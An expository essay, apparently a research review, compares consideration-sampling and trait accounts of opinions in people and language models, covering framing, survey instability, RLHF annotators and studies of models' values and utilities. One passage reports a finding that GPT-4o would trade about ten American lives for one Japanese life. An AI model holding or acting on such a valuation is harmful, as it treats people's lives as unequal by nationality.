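The free speech story could make people more tolerant by changing which considerations come to mind or by changing their weights, but people's answers should be less stable under the first mechanism. Suppose someone has one reason to allow the rally and one equally good reason to ban it. If they answer from a single consideration, the story might raise the chance of drawing the reason to allow it from 50% to 75%. They would then support the rally three-quarters of the time and give different answers in two interviews 37.5% of the time. If both reasons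 always come to mind, the story might instead raise the weight on free speech from 0.5 to 0.75. The weighted sum would then be $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, and they would support the rally every time.

The finding on accessibility is not decisive. Almost any story about a Klan rally will make people think of both free speech and disorder, so a frame can do little to make either more accessible. Less familiar issues would be a better test of accessibility. The ratings of importance could also partly reflect the verdict, if people who have decided against the rally then say that public order matters a great deal. Even so, the experiment shows that a shift towards the considerations in a frame does not by itself prove that the frame worked by bringing them to mind.

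### When frames compete

Most framing experiments give people only one side, unlike most political debates. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, gave some people both sides at once. The frames then did little to move people away from their own values, and people tended to choose the side that matched their general political principles.

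Simple sampling predicts something close to this result. If 80% of a person's considerations are liberal, and two opposing frames each double the chance of drawing the considerations they favour, the odds of drawing a liberal one are still 80 to 20. Balanced frames should therefore cancel out, and answers should reflect the person's own mix of considerations. The frames may also bring more considerations to mind, which would fit Zaller's finding that adding an argument for each side made answers slightly steadier. But a trait account can explain the result equally well, since two opposing measurement errors would also cancel.

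The results are harder to explain when some frames are more convincing than others. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested how convincing people found frames about limits on urban growth and a hate group's rally, then used those frames in experiments. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. A strong frame usually beat a weak one, and a weak frame could backfire when people saw it next to a strong argument for the other side.

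Chong and Druckman's results suggest that people judge how good a reason is as well as responding to its salience, at least when a competing frame encourages them to compare. If only salience mattered, seeing a weak frame twice should have made up for some of its weakness. Judging reasons this way is closer to weighting considerations than to sampling them. Zaller and Feldman could allow for it by letting some considerations count for more in the average, but salience would then explain less of the result.

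### Do people just recall a verdict?

Another objection is that people may recall an answer instead of constructing one. Hastie and Park argued in 1986 that people often form a judgement as information comes in and later recall it without the reasons behind it. A voter might hear about a candidate for months, adjust their opinion each time, and by election day remember little except that they dislike her. If an interviewer asks for reasons, the thoughts that come to mind may have nothing to do with how the voter reached that opinion.

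Zaller and Feldman accept that this happens and expect that theories of political attitudes will eventually have to include it. They reply that researchers had found evidence of such running judgements about people but not about policies, and that surveys cover too many policies, most of them too obscure, for anyone to keep a verdict ready on each. This argument is convincing for job guarantees or the level of government services, but less so for abortion, where many people surely made up their minds long ago and the vulnerable group in the 1989 experiment shifted by only 4 points.

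### Where does the random variation come from?

The account explains both directional shifts and random variation with the same sampling process. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) presents the most direct evidence that the two may have different causes.

In the basic design, people choose between two invented political candidates who differ in characteristics such as party, age and education. They then compare several other pairs before seeing the first pair again. Only moments have passed, so nothing relevant should have changed. In an earlier study with the same design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned noticing a repeated question. People also have no existing opinion of an invented candidate, though they can still fall back on their usual party.

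Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Jenke and King found a similar rate in a 1948 panel study, where between 11% and 33% of people changed their reported vote over a month. The 23.0% figure may be inflated because the candidates usually appeared in the opposite order the second time, so anyone who always picked the one on the left would count as having changed their answer.

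Jenke and King then reasoned that if people change their answers because different considerations are salient each time, priming the same consideration before both questions should make the answers more stable. They tried five primes: another choice between candidates, three quotations about the value of young leaders, of moral and empathetic leaders, and of diverse leaders, and statistics on how few women hold office. None of the five significantly changed how often people switched.

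The primes had some effect on which candidate people chose. Jenke and King's supplementary appendix gives results for the last four primes, from a survey of 1,037 people. The prime about age shifted choices by 11.3 percentage points the first time people saw the pair, and the prime about gender shifted them by 10.8 points the second time. The prime about personal qualities had a borderline effect of 9.1 points the first time, and the one about race had no clear effect. Even the two significant shifts are tentative, because neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the eight comparisons made.

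Taken at face value, these results weaken the account's explanation of random variation more than its explanation of directional shifts. Raising an idea shifted people's choices, as the account predicts. But holding that idea constant did not make their answers more repeatable, which suggests that most of the randomness did not come from changes in which idea was most salient.

However, the account does not clearly predict that a one-sided prime will make answers more stable. Suppose that half of a population has considerations split 80/20 in favour of candidate A and the other half has them split 80/20 in favour of B, and that everyone answers from one consideration. Without a prime, 32% of people in each half change their answer. Now suppose a prime doubles the odds of drawing a consideration that favours A:

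| | Choose A, no prime | Choose A, primed | Change answer, no prime | Change answer, primed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People leaning towards A | 80% | 89% | 32% | 20% |
| People leaning towards B | 20% | 33% | 32% | 44% |
| Everyone | 50% | 61% | 32% | 32% |

The prime makes A's supporters steadier and B's supporters less steady, and the two changes cancel out. Overall, choices shift by 11 points and instability doesn't change, which is very close to what Jenke and King found. A better test would measure which way people lean beforehand and check whether the prime affects the two groups in opposite ways.

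The survey was also too small to rule out a useful effect. If its five groups were about the same size, each had roughly 200 people, and the margin of error on a difference in instability would be about 8 percentage points. A prime could have cut instability from 23% to 16% without the researchers being able to detect it.

### What else makes answers unstable?

Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", or randomness that comes from the person rather than from a badly written question. Some of their evidence points to attention. People who spent about two seconds on a choice were no more consistent than coin flips. Instability fell to about 22% among people who took ten seconds, and was no lower among those who took longer. Random time limits confirmed the initial drop, with instability falling from about 50% at two seconds to 26% at six.

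The early drop fits the account, because people with more time can draw on more considerations. The plateau fits less well, although slow respondents may have been distracted rather than thinking hard. People who said they were very preoccupied before the survey changed their answers 13 percentage points more often than those who said they were not preoccupied at all.

Stray thoughts could act as random primes. Jenke and King asked people whose minds had wandered what they had been thinking about, and judged that only 3.5 to 5% of these thoughts could conceivably have influenced the answer. Most distractions probably take time away from the question. Relevant thoughts could still vary, for example if a person notices a candidate's age on one reading and party on the next.

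An eye-tracking experiment by Jenke and King gives some support to that possibility. They recorded where people looked each time they saw the same pair of candidates. The more a person's gaze paths differed between the two viewings, the more likely that person was to change their answer. Looking at different facts about the candidates is a fairly literal way of sampling different considerations. The result is only a correlation, though, and webcam eye-tracking is imprecise.

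In eight other studies, Jenke and King tried to remove any doubt about which option was better. In a typical one, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, gave no other information, and asked for votes in four separate races. Someone trying to do as well as possible should pick A every time. On average, about half of the people did not consistently choose the better option.

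Jenke and King suggest that many people match probabilities, choosing A about 75% of the time because A has a 75% chance of being better. Such a person would change their answer exactly as often as someone who draws a single consideration from a 75/25 mix, so repeated answers alone cannot distinguish the two. Sampling is less plausible in the voting task because there is only one fact to consider. But some people may have deliberately spread their votes over the four races as a hedge, rather than choosing at random.

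Jenke and King list averaging over salient considerations, as in Zaller and Feldman's theory, among the processes that may contribute to intrinsic stochasticity, and their argument does not depend on which process is correct. Their results count against the claim that shifting considerations explain most of the random variation, but such shifts may still explain some of it.

Jenke and King also ran one test on a language model, to check that AI bots had not contaminated their surveys. They had Anthropic's Claude simulate 1,500 respondents who matched the real ones on characteristics such as age, race, income, party and 2024 vote. The simulated respondents answered the same questions twice and changed their answers far less often than people did. Jenke and King attribute this to the well-known tendency of language models to give overly uniform answers. Claude was playing assigned characters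 and, unlike people, had no job or health worries to distract it halfway through a survey, so the result does not show that it has firmer political views than people do.

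## How can the account be stated for a language model?

Claude's simulated respondents repeated their answers more often than people did, but Zaller and Feldman's axioms do not specify how often a model should. They refer to thoughts that come to mind and to what someone has been thinking about recently, and it is unclear what either means for a model. A version for models can keep the structure of the theory without assuming anything about minds:

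$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_S P(S \mid x)\,P(y \mid S, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $S$ is a set of considerations. $P(S \mid x)$ is the chance that the prompt brings up exactly that set, and $P(y \mid S, x)$ is the chance of the answer given that set and the prompt. Adding up the product of the two over every possible set gives the overall chance of the answer.

In a hypothetical example, a language model is asked whether moderators should remove a post, and only two considerations are available, harm and free speech. The figures in the table are invented.

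| Considerations that come up | Chance with plain wording | Chance with "unsafe" in the prompt | Chance of "remove" given these considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Free speech only | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 50% |

With the plain wording, the chance of "remove" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 58%. The word "unsafe" raises that chance to 74% only by changing which considerations come up.

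A wording could also change $P(y \mid S, x)$. If "unsafe" did not change which considerations came up, but made the model choose removal 90% of the time when both came up, the overall chance of removal would rise to 66%. This is the distinction between accessibility and weight from the Ku Klux Klan experiments. The distinctive claim of the consideration-sampling account is that wording mainly changes $P(S \mid x)$. In its strictest form, the account implies that two wordings that bring up the same considerations should get the same answers equally often.

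The formula also shows how much of the random variation comes from considerations. If $p$ is the overall chance of "remove" and $p_S$ is the chance given a particular set, then

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[p_S(1-p_S)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_S)$$

The left side is the total variance of the answer. $\mathrm{Var}(p_S)$ is the part due to different considerations coming up on different occasions, and the other term is the randomness that remains after the considerations have come up. With the plain wording in the table, each accounts for about half of the total. Jenke and King's priming results suggest that the remaining randomness may be large in people, but for models it has to be measured.

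### Why considerations need their own measure

The formula is a theorem of probability, so it holds whatever $S$ stands for. If $S$ were the character the model is playing, the same formula would describe the simulator account. The fact that the considerations account can be written this way is therefore not evidence for it.

The account also becomes circular if researchers infer the considerations from the answers, because every possible answer would then confirm it. If the model chose "remove", they could say that harm must have been salient, and if it chose "keep", they could say that free speech must have been.

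Zaller and Feldman made a similar complaint about an older idea, that attitudes are stable when they are well "crystallized". Nobody had explained how to measure crystallization except by checking whether answers were stable. They tried to avoid this problem by asking open-ended questions, but considerations were hard to count because they could not always tell whether someone's remarks on the same side were separate considerations or one idea in different words. Anyone counting the reasons in a model's output will face the same difficulty.

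Researchers can get around this problem by supplying the considerations themselves. *MillStone* (2025) treats a model's stance on an issue as a function of the set of arguments in the prompt, and defines a model as open-minded on an issue if two different sets of arguments produce different stances. If answers vary at random, researchers would need to compare shares of repeated answers, because noise alone could make a model look open-minded. Supplying arguments is a fairly direct way to estimate $P(y \mid S, x)$, although the model may still bring in reasons that nobody supplied. However, it does not show which considerations would have come up without those arguments, which is the subject of the account's main claim.

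### What is a consideration in a model?

One candidate is a reason that the model writes in its reasoning trace. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, use the same formula with the trace $z$ in place of $S$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

They developed it to train models on problems with correct answers, such as mathematics, and did not study values. They point out that a model's probability of giving an answer after thinking differs from its probability of giving the same answer without thinking. A model can therefore have two answer distributions for one question, and a frame might shift one more than the other.

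Written reasons are easy to observe, and they come before the final answer, unlike the explanations people gave after choosing. But researchers have to identify these reasons without looking at the answer. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, a language model lists every factor that a trace mentions and, separately, the factors used in the decision. The instructions restrict the second list to factors relevant to the chosen option, so it would match the choice even if none of those factors had influenced it. A test of the account would therefore need the full list of factors mentioned.

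*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to check how much a written reason affects the answer, which is to stop a trace at several points, have the model finish it many times from each point, and count the final answers. Suppose 50% of the continuations that start just before a sentence about harm end in "remove", compared with 80% of those that start just after it. Adding the sentence made "remove" more likely, though perhaps through its tone rather than the reason it gives. Whether reasons in traces generally decide answers is a separate empirical question.

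The closest existing model of this kind comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They use a language model as a component in a theory of how people make decisions:

1. The person observes something, such as an apple and a banana on a table.
2. The observation triggers a search of memory, which might turn up "Alice likes to eat apples".
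3. The retrieved text goes into a temporary workspace, along with any conclusions that the language model draws from it.
4. The language model continues the text in the workspace, and the continuation is the person's action.

A stored memory cannot affect the action unless it enters the workspace. If Alice also retrieves a memory that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple, she will probably eat the banana. This process is close to the strict version of the account, but the draws are not independent because each item in the workspace affects what comes next. For example, one thought about harm may lead to another.

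Leibo and colleagues also suggest that people eventually absorb information they retrieve often, and that it then affects their actions without entering the workspace. Training stores a lot of information in a model's parameters, so a consideration could likewise influence an answer without appearing in the trace.

The other candidate is an internal representation that the prompt activates, meaning a pattern of network activity that corresponds to an idea such as harm. This would apply even to models that answer immediately. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly proposes, on theoretical grounds, that a prompt strengthens associations that support one another and suppresses others, which makes some value-laden continuations more likely.

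An earlier paper, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021), proposes that a model infers a hidden "concept" from the examples in a prompt and answers accordingly. This concept is a property of a whole document and is closer to a type of text than to a reason for taking a side. The simulator account therefore fits the theory at least as well as the considerations account does.

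To test the internal version, researchers would need to find the representation of a consideration, show that a frame makes it more active, and then alter its activity directly to see whether the answer changes.

The two candidates also differ on what "sampling" means. When a model answers with its first token, the same prompt produces almost the same internal activity every time, so one set of considerations has a probability close to 1. Answers vary between repeats only because the software draws that token at random. The account could then still explain framing effects, but not response instability. Traces can contain different reasons each time, so they are closer to what Zaller and Feldman had in mind.

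### How models differ from people

A model does not remember one conversation in the next. (Some chat products save notes about a user and add them to later prompts, but these notes are part of $x$.) A person in a second interview may remember their earlier answer or have just read about teacher layoffs, but for a model, any difference in salience between two conversations must come from the prompt or from text the model has already written, and researchers can control or record both. Training could still leave a model with a ready verdict that it gives without weighing anything, so a repeated answer does not prove that the same considerations came up twice.

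Temperature zero, which has no human equivalent, should make even a model closely divided between answers repeat the same one. In practice its answers can still vary, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a computation that is repeatable for a given batch can still vary for users, because they do not control which batch their request joins. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses.

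Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's preferred next token when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and each time the top two tokens had been split no wider than about 51–49. One-word answers should therefore rarely change. But a long trace has many near ties, and one different word can lead to different reasons. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of responses differed in at least one token before the model was retrained to reduce this.

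The answer a model gives at temperature zero may not be the one it gives most often when sampled at a higher temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, 40% of traces start with harm and end in "remove", 35% start with free speech and end in "keep", and 25% start with the user's clean record and also end in "keep". At temperature zero, every trace would start with harm and end in "remove", although 60% of the traces sampled at a temperature of 1 end in "keep". Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature. One model accepts only a temperature of 1, according to an error message that a user quotes in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

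Researchers can also read a model's answer distribution from its token probabilities. The standard method, described in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), is to take the probability of each answer letter as the next token and rescale these probabilities to add up to one. If "A" has a probability of 45% and "B" has 30% on a two-option question, with the rest spread over other tokens, the estimates are 60% and 40%. No survey can measure one person's answer distribution this directly, because people remember the question when asked again.

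Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, extend the method to answers that come after other text. They read the probabilities at the first token that settles the choice, then average over many runs because the text before that token varies. They prove that this average equals the share of each answer under repeated sampling at a temperature of 1. This holds because, given the text so far, the rescaled probabilities are the chances of each choice, so averaging them over all possible texts gives the overall chances. In a study of simulated consumers, the method needed about a twentieth of the computation that counting answers did.

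Probabilities also give a better measure of framing effects than answers at temperature zero. A frame that moves the chance of "remove" from 49% to 51% flips the temperature-zero answer, while a frame that moves it from 1% to 49% has a far larger effect but leaves the answer unchanged.

The advantage mostly disappears when a model reasons first. Once a trace has concluded that moderators should remove the post, the probability of "remove" after it is close to 100%, which is $P(y \mid S, x)$ for that trace rather than $P(y \mid x)$. If every trace settles the answer, researchers learn no more from the probabilities than from counting the answers, and they have to run many traces to estimate $P(y \mid x)$.

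There are also two practical problems. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation significantly affected token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had a negligible effect near 0 or 1, so readings are least exact on the divided issues that matter most to the account. Developers may also withhold the probabilities. Another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an OpenAI error message stating that they are not available for reasoning models, although one user got some from GPT-5.1.

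### How much should a frame shift the answer?

Kułakowski (2008), in *Opinion polarization in the Receipt-Accept-Sample model*, restates the mathematics of Zaller's 1992 book. The chance that a person takes the "for" side is

$$q = \frac{F}{F + A}$$

where $F$ and $A$ are the total accessibility of messages for and against. Each message counts according to the chances that the person received it, accepted it and can recall it. For a model, a frame could multiply $F$ by some factor. Suppose that it doubles $F$, and that the model draws three considerations independently and goes with the majority. The chance of a "for" answer is then $3q^2(1-q) + q^3$.

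On a divided issue where 60% of draws are "for", a frame that doubles the odds of a "for" draw raises that share to 75% and the chance of a "for" answer from 65% to 84%. On a lopsided issue where 95% of draws are "for", the same frame raises the chance of a "for" answer only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The table also covers an issue that leans "against" and larger numbers of draws.

| Share of "for" draws | "For" answers, 3 draws | "For" answers, 9 draws | "For" answers, 101 draws |
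|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, framed to 75% | 65% → 84% | 73% → 95% | 98% → almost 100% |
| 40%, framed to 57% | 35% → 61% | 27% → 67% | 2% → 93% |

More draws make answers more repeatable, as they do for people. But with nine draws the frame still shifts the answer on the 60% issue by about 20 points, because every draw comes from the same mix of considerations, which the frame has skewed.

With a very large number of draws, the frame has a large effect only if it changes which side has the majority. If the original "for" share is 60%, the "for" side already has the majority, and the frame's effect shrinks toward zero as the number of draws grows. If the original share is 40%, the frame gives the "for" side the majority, and the model gives nearly opposite answers to the two wordings. Doubling the odds reverses the majority whenever the original "for" share is between a third and a half.

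The same applies to running several traces and taking the most common answer, which is often done to make models more reliable. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes this as sharpening the answer distribution, so that in the limit the model always gives the answer with the most support across traces. On the 40% issue with three draws per trace, most traces would answer "against" with the plain wording and "for" with the frame. Voting over enough traces would make the answer to each wording almost perfectly repeatable, so the frame would almost always change the answer from "against" to "for".

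These figures assume that the draws are independent. If one thought about harm makes the next more likely, as in Leibo and colleagues' model, nine written reasons may be equivalent to only three or four independent ones.

### What about the people who train models?

Researchers have applied Zaller's theory to the people who supply AI training data, rather than to the models themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, people called annotators rate or compare a model's responses. A separate reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled preference on value-laden questions and construct one from whatever is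 salient.

Some annotators rated the same or similar material more than once. Their ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs from the PRISM dataset and 240 of 673 pairs from the PluriHarms dataset. One PluriHarms annotator gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator had given clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, Converse's explanation, including one in which an annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. They judged another 14 to be constructed preferences, the category closest to Zaller and Feldman's theory. In one of these, an annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps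 because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

That explanation is plausible, but it too infers considerations from answers. The classification relied on the ratings and the content of the exchanges, with no record of what the annotators had in mind. Careless reading could explain some of the same cases, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

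The inconsistency can still affect results after ratings are aggregated. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would improve the reward model.

They did not test any model's answers, and a model trained on ratings from annotators who sample considerations may not sample them itself. Because a reward model learns from many people at once, much of the random variation in their ratings could cancel out. If the model did pick up the annotators' sensitivity to wording, it might have learned a fixed reaction to certain words rather than drawing new considerations for each answer. And a model trained on perfectly consistent ratings could still sample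 from the conflicting arguments in its pretraining data.

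## What do trait accounts say about models' values?

A model that learned from conflicting arguments and inconsistent ratings could still come out of training with a settled leaning. On a trait account, each answer combines that leaning with some error:

$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the score from one answer, $T$ is the stable value behind it, and $E$ is the error. If the account is right, two different ways of measuring $T$ should roughly agree.

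Trait accounts come in two forms. Some researchers treat a model's values as psychological traits and measure them by questionnaire. Others have the model make many choices and use those choices to infer a utility for each outcome.

### Values measured by questionnaire

Most questionnaire studies use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values (19 in a later version), such as benevolence, security and power. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so people who prize independence also tend to prize novelty and care less about conformity. The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes what matters to different imaginary people, and respondents rate how similar they are to each one.

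In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave a 57-item version to six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Each model answered all the items in a single conversation, and repeated this 300 times with each of five prompts. They compared the answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

Many combinations of model and prompt ranked the values much as people do, with correlations above 0.8. GPT-4 with a plain prompt was an exception. It ranked following rules first, where people rank it 16th, and caring for people close to them 18th, where people rank it first.

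The correlations between values were less human-like. For each model, Rozen and colleagues drew a map that placed values that rise and fall together close to each other, and measured its misfit with the human map, where 0 is a perfect match. With the plain prompt, the misfit ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. It fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when the prompt added "Answer as a person that is" followed by a phrase about one value, such as obeying all rules and laws. Most models then also gave higher scores to that value's neighbours on the circle and lower scores to distant values.

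The poor fit with the plain prompt is weaker evidence against traits than it looks, because the human circle comes from differences *between* people. If one person with perfectly stable values filled in the questionnaire 300 times, their answers would vary only by error, and no circle would appear. With the plain prompt, the models also responded inconsistently to items that measure the same value, which is stronger evidence against traits.

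Newer models appear to do better on that test. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* and found that items about the same value usually got similar scores. Two versions of the questionnaire also ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74.

Song and colleagues then measured values using 104 realistic queries, such as requests for advice. Each query had five prewritten responses that human ratings had linked to particular values. For each value, they averaged the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the linked responses. The resulting rankings correlated with the two questionnaires at only 0.31 and 0.28. Responses linked to the same value were no more alike in probability than randomly grouped ones.

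They attribute the consistency to the questionnaire, because its items make it obvious which value they measure, so a model can recognise the topic and give the answer its training favours.

A defender of traits could blame measurement error, because noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them. In classical test theory, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

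where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that is not error. If the questionnaires have a reliability of about 0.74 and both methods measure exactly the same values, an observed correlation of 0.31 requires the other measure to have a reliability of about 0.13. That would make it almost entirely noise. This is possible, since the probability of a whole paragraph depends heavily on its style, but it would leave little evidence that the questionnaire scores say anything about how the models respond to users.

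### Utilities inferred from choices

The utility form of the trait account relies on a model's choices between outcomes instead of its descriptions of itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

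The answers give a probability for each pair, such as a 70% chance of choosing the kayak over a horse. Asking about every pair would take too many queries, so an algorithm picked pairs that looked closely matched or involved outcomes it had rarely compared.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome $o$ a mean utility $\mu(o)$ and some random variation around it:

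$$U(o) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(o), \sigma^2(o))$$

Each time the language model compares two outcomes, it is as if it drew a utility for each from these bell curves and chose the higher one. The chance that it prefers $x$ to $y$ depends on the gap between their means, $d = \mu(x)-\mu(y)$, and on their combined spread, $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the ratio into a probability using the standard bell curve.

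Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 1. The first beats the second with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 76%, and the second beats the third equally often. The formula predicts that the first will beat the third 92% of the time. Researchers can test that prediction on choices they did not use to fit the utilities, so a good fit does more than redescribe the data.

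The same example shows how a trait account explains instability. If someone asks about the first pair twice, the answers will match only 64% of the time, although neither mean utility has changed.

On several measures, the models' choices became more coherent with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues mostly tracked with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

- Larger models had more definite preferences, and kept them more often when the options swapped places.
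- They rarely preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Such cycles turned up in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices.
- The fitted utilities predicted more of their held-out choices.
- In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

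Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, including some disturbing ones. For example, they estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The fit does not show that a stored utility produces the choices, though. Suppose that each time a language model considers an outcome, it averages several considerations drawn at random. Averages of many independent draws tend to follow a bell curve, so the Thurstonian model would fit those choices well too. When a prompt raises new reasons, the mean of the curve should stay roughly the same on a trait account but move on the consideration-sampling account.

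### What the robustness checks left out

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities changed when they altered the prompt in five ways, and reported results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, changed the option labels, and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. They also varied the framing, for example by asking which option the model would select instead of which it preferred. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

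That is good evidence that the choices aren't mere artefacts of wording. But none of these changes gives the model a new reason to favour an outcome. A missing comma or a log about a plotting library shouldn't make poverty or kayaks more salient, so the consideration-sampling account also predicts that the utilities will barely change. The informative test would be to mention a consideration, such as a policy's cost, before asking the model to compare that policy with something else.

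Some answers depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was option A. In either order, it took the money when the offer was $10,000 and the car when the offer was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as a learned way to express indifference, and they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities predict held-out choices better. Averaging is sensible, but a position bias that matters only when preferences are weak would produce the same improvement.

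### Do the rankings extend to new cases?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that researchers can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They asked whether a model's preferences carry over to stronger and weaker versions of the same outcome. A model that prefers a good outcome to some alternative should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative.

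They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a ladder of seven steps, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and a language model. They compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, in 16 configurations of recent models. If a model is coherent, the rate at which it prefers a step to a given statement should never fall as the steps become more desirable.

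On average, only 59.5% of the win-rate curves met this condition. Scores ranged from 10.1% for a base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. They did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%, from smallest to largest. Reasoning raised all three scores, but the middle size still scored highest.

A curve contains 140 answers, and one changed answer can be enough to make it fail this measure. But a flat curve passes, so a model that ignored the steps completely would get a perfect score. That may have helped Opus 4.6, whose curves were notably flat.

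The other results fit trait accounts much better. The closest steadily rising curve explained about 93% of the variation in a typical set of win rates. Ajayi and colleagues also used the steps to predict held-out choices. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it did not, their regression gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the steps were shuffled. So the models responded to how good an outcome was, although win rates did not always rise as outcomes improved.

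The failure rate varied by topic. Among models without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training data contain more disagreement about the last two. That fits the consideration-sampling account, in which mixed considerations make choices easier to disturb. However, the comparison covers only eight ladders, and only one of them is about religion.

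### Is there a ranking before averaging?

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeats and option orders before looking for coherence. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked at the choices before averaging them. They gave five models pairs of short stories about violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care, and asked which was morally worse. They used six sets of stories at different levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders. Keeping the two orders separate gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. They turned reasoning off and read the probability of each choice from the first token.

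In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Wasson and colleagues describe this as partial and unstable structure, but if a coin flip decided each majority choice, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. However, only eight sets had a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability on every pair.

A third test allowed a model to hold several complete rankings of the principles and draw one for each answer. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed. The Thurstonian model is a special case of this kind of mixture, so at most 13 sets could fit it exactly. The result also rules out this simple version of sampling for the other 47 sets. Zaller and Feldman's theory does not need complete rankings, because each pair of stories could bring up different considerations.

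Swapping the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes may have been small, since moving one principle by one place counts. Others were larger, as in one of Grok's sets, where violations of physical care went from the worst of the seven to the second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. For at least three of them, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A hypothetical example with three principles shows how this can happen:

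| | Chance of judging A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 55% |

Both sets contain a cycle, but the average gives the ranking A, B, C.

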